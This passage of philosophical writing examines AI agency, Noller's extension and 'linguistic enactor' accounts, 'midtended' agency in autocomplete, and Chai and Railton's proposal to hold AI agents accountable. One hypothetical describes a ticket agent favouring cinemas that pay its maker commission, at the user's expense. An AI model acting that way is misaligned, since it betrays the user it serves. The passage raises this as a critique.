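Symons and Abumusab based their verdict on the chatbots of 2023, which they described as unable to modify their goals or rethink the purposes of their actions. Today's agents are better at revising sub-goals. They can change bank accounts and computer files as well as conversations, which strengthens the case for assessing their social effects. The objection that a system can follow norms without having any of its own applies to these agents as much as to the older chatbots.

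### Including the user

Noller (2024), in *Extended human agency*, would object to assessing an AI system apart from the people who use it. He describes AI as an "extension relation", in which human purposes and the workings of AI are closely connected, rather than as a subject or just a tool. For example, a woman who uses a program to translate a letter pursues her own purpose using patterns in other people's writing. If she has published anything online, the training data may include her own sentences. This is one reason Noller thinks AI differs from a thermometer, which its user only has to read.

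Noller holds that purposes always come from people, individually or collectively. This agrees with Barandiaran and Almendros's conclusion about normativity, but they go on to ask what the machine is if it isn't an agent. Noller thinks this question becomes less important once people consider how AI fits into their lives. He thinks it matters more whether AI serves purposes that people have set for themselves and remain responsible for.

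This is a sensible way to look at a translation program, but the origin of a purpose doesn't settle who is acting. An employee who gets every task from her manager still acts when she carries it out. Noller could reply that she has made the manager's purpose her own, and that an AI system cannot do this. That reply relies on a difference between the employee and the system, so he would still have to ask what the system is like.

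Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, goes further and argues that language models help to constitute human agency. He calls them "linguistic enactors" because they take part in how people make sense of things through dialogue rather than through a body. He also discusses critics who find such accounts too harmonious. Aagaard points out that people often use digital devices against their better judgement and can lose skills by relying on automated systems. Haraldsen adds that companies design many digital systems to serve interests other than the users'. If the ticket agent favoured cinemas that paid its maker a commission, it would extend the company's agency as well as the user's, possibly at her expense. An assessor should therefore check for conflicts between the developer's norms and the user's.

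Barandiaran and Almendros describe a closer connection between person and program. A person writing alone produces sentences and then judges whether they express what she meant. An autocomplete program that can draw on her earlier documents may suggest a sentence before she knows what she wants to write, and she may accept it as her own. They call this "midtended" agency, because the intention forms partly between the writer and the program. A notebook cannot help form an intention in this way, because it contains only what someone has written in it.

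Without the program, the writer might work more slowly and produce a different essay, but she could still write and judge the result. The program contributed to this essay and perhaps to some of the intentions behind it. That supports a constitutive claim about this piece of writing, but not about her being an agent at all. It would be more worrying if, after years of accepting suggestions, she could no longer decide what she wanted to say without them, though even then the program might only have caused the loss, without ever being part of what made her an agent.

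### Who answers for the system

For the near future, Chai and Railton place responsibility for what an AI agent does with its producer or its user. They see a gap in responsibility when neither is at fault. For example, an autonomous vehicle that has passed every safety test might cause an accident even though the person supervising it was careful. They suggest it may then make sense to hold the AI agent itself accountable by restricting its resources or freedom of action. This would hinder the agent in pursuing its goals, and it could learn from that. They cite companies as a precedent, since the law can fine them or break them up even though they have no unified mind.

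Such a penalty works only if it affects the system that caused the harm and changes what that system does later. A thermostat cannot learn from a penalty, and neither can a chatbot that keeps no record of its conversations. An agent with memory might record that it has lost access to a bank account and plan differently. But if its developer replaced the model or cleared its memory, it would be unclear whether the penalty still applied to the same agent. Chai and Railton recognise this problem and say that the law will need reliable ways to identify AI agents.

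The comparison with companies is also weaker than it looks, because a company usually has its own property from which to pay compensation, while an AI agent normally has only what its owner lets it use. Restricting the agent might prevent another accident, but it would not compensate the person who was hurt. Even when the producer and user have both been careful, a legislature could require one of them to carry insurance, as many countries do with car owners, without first deciding whether the system is an agent.
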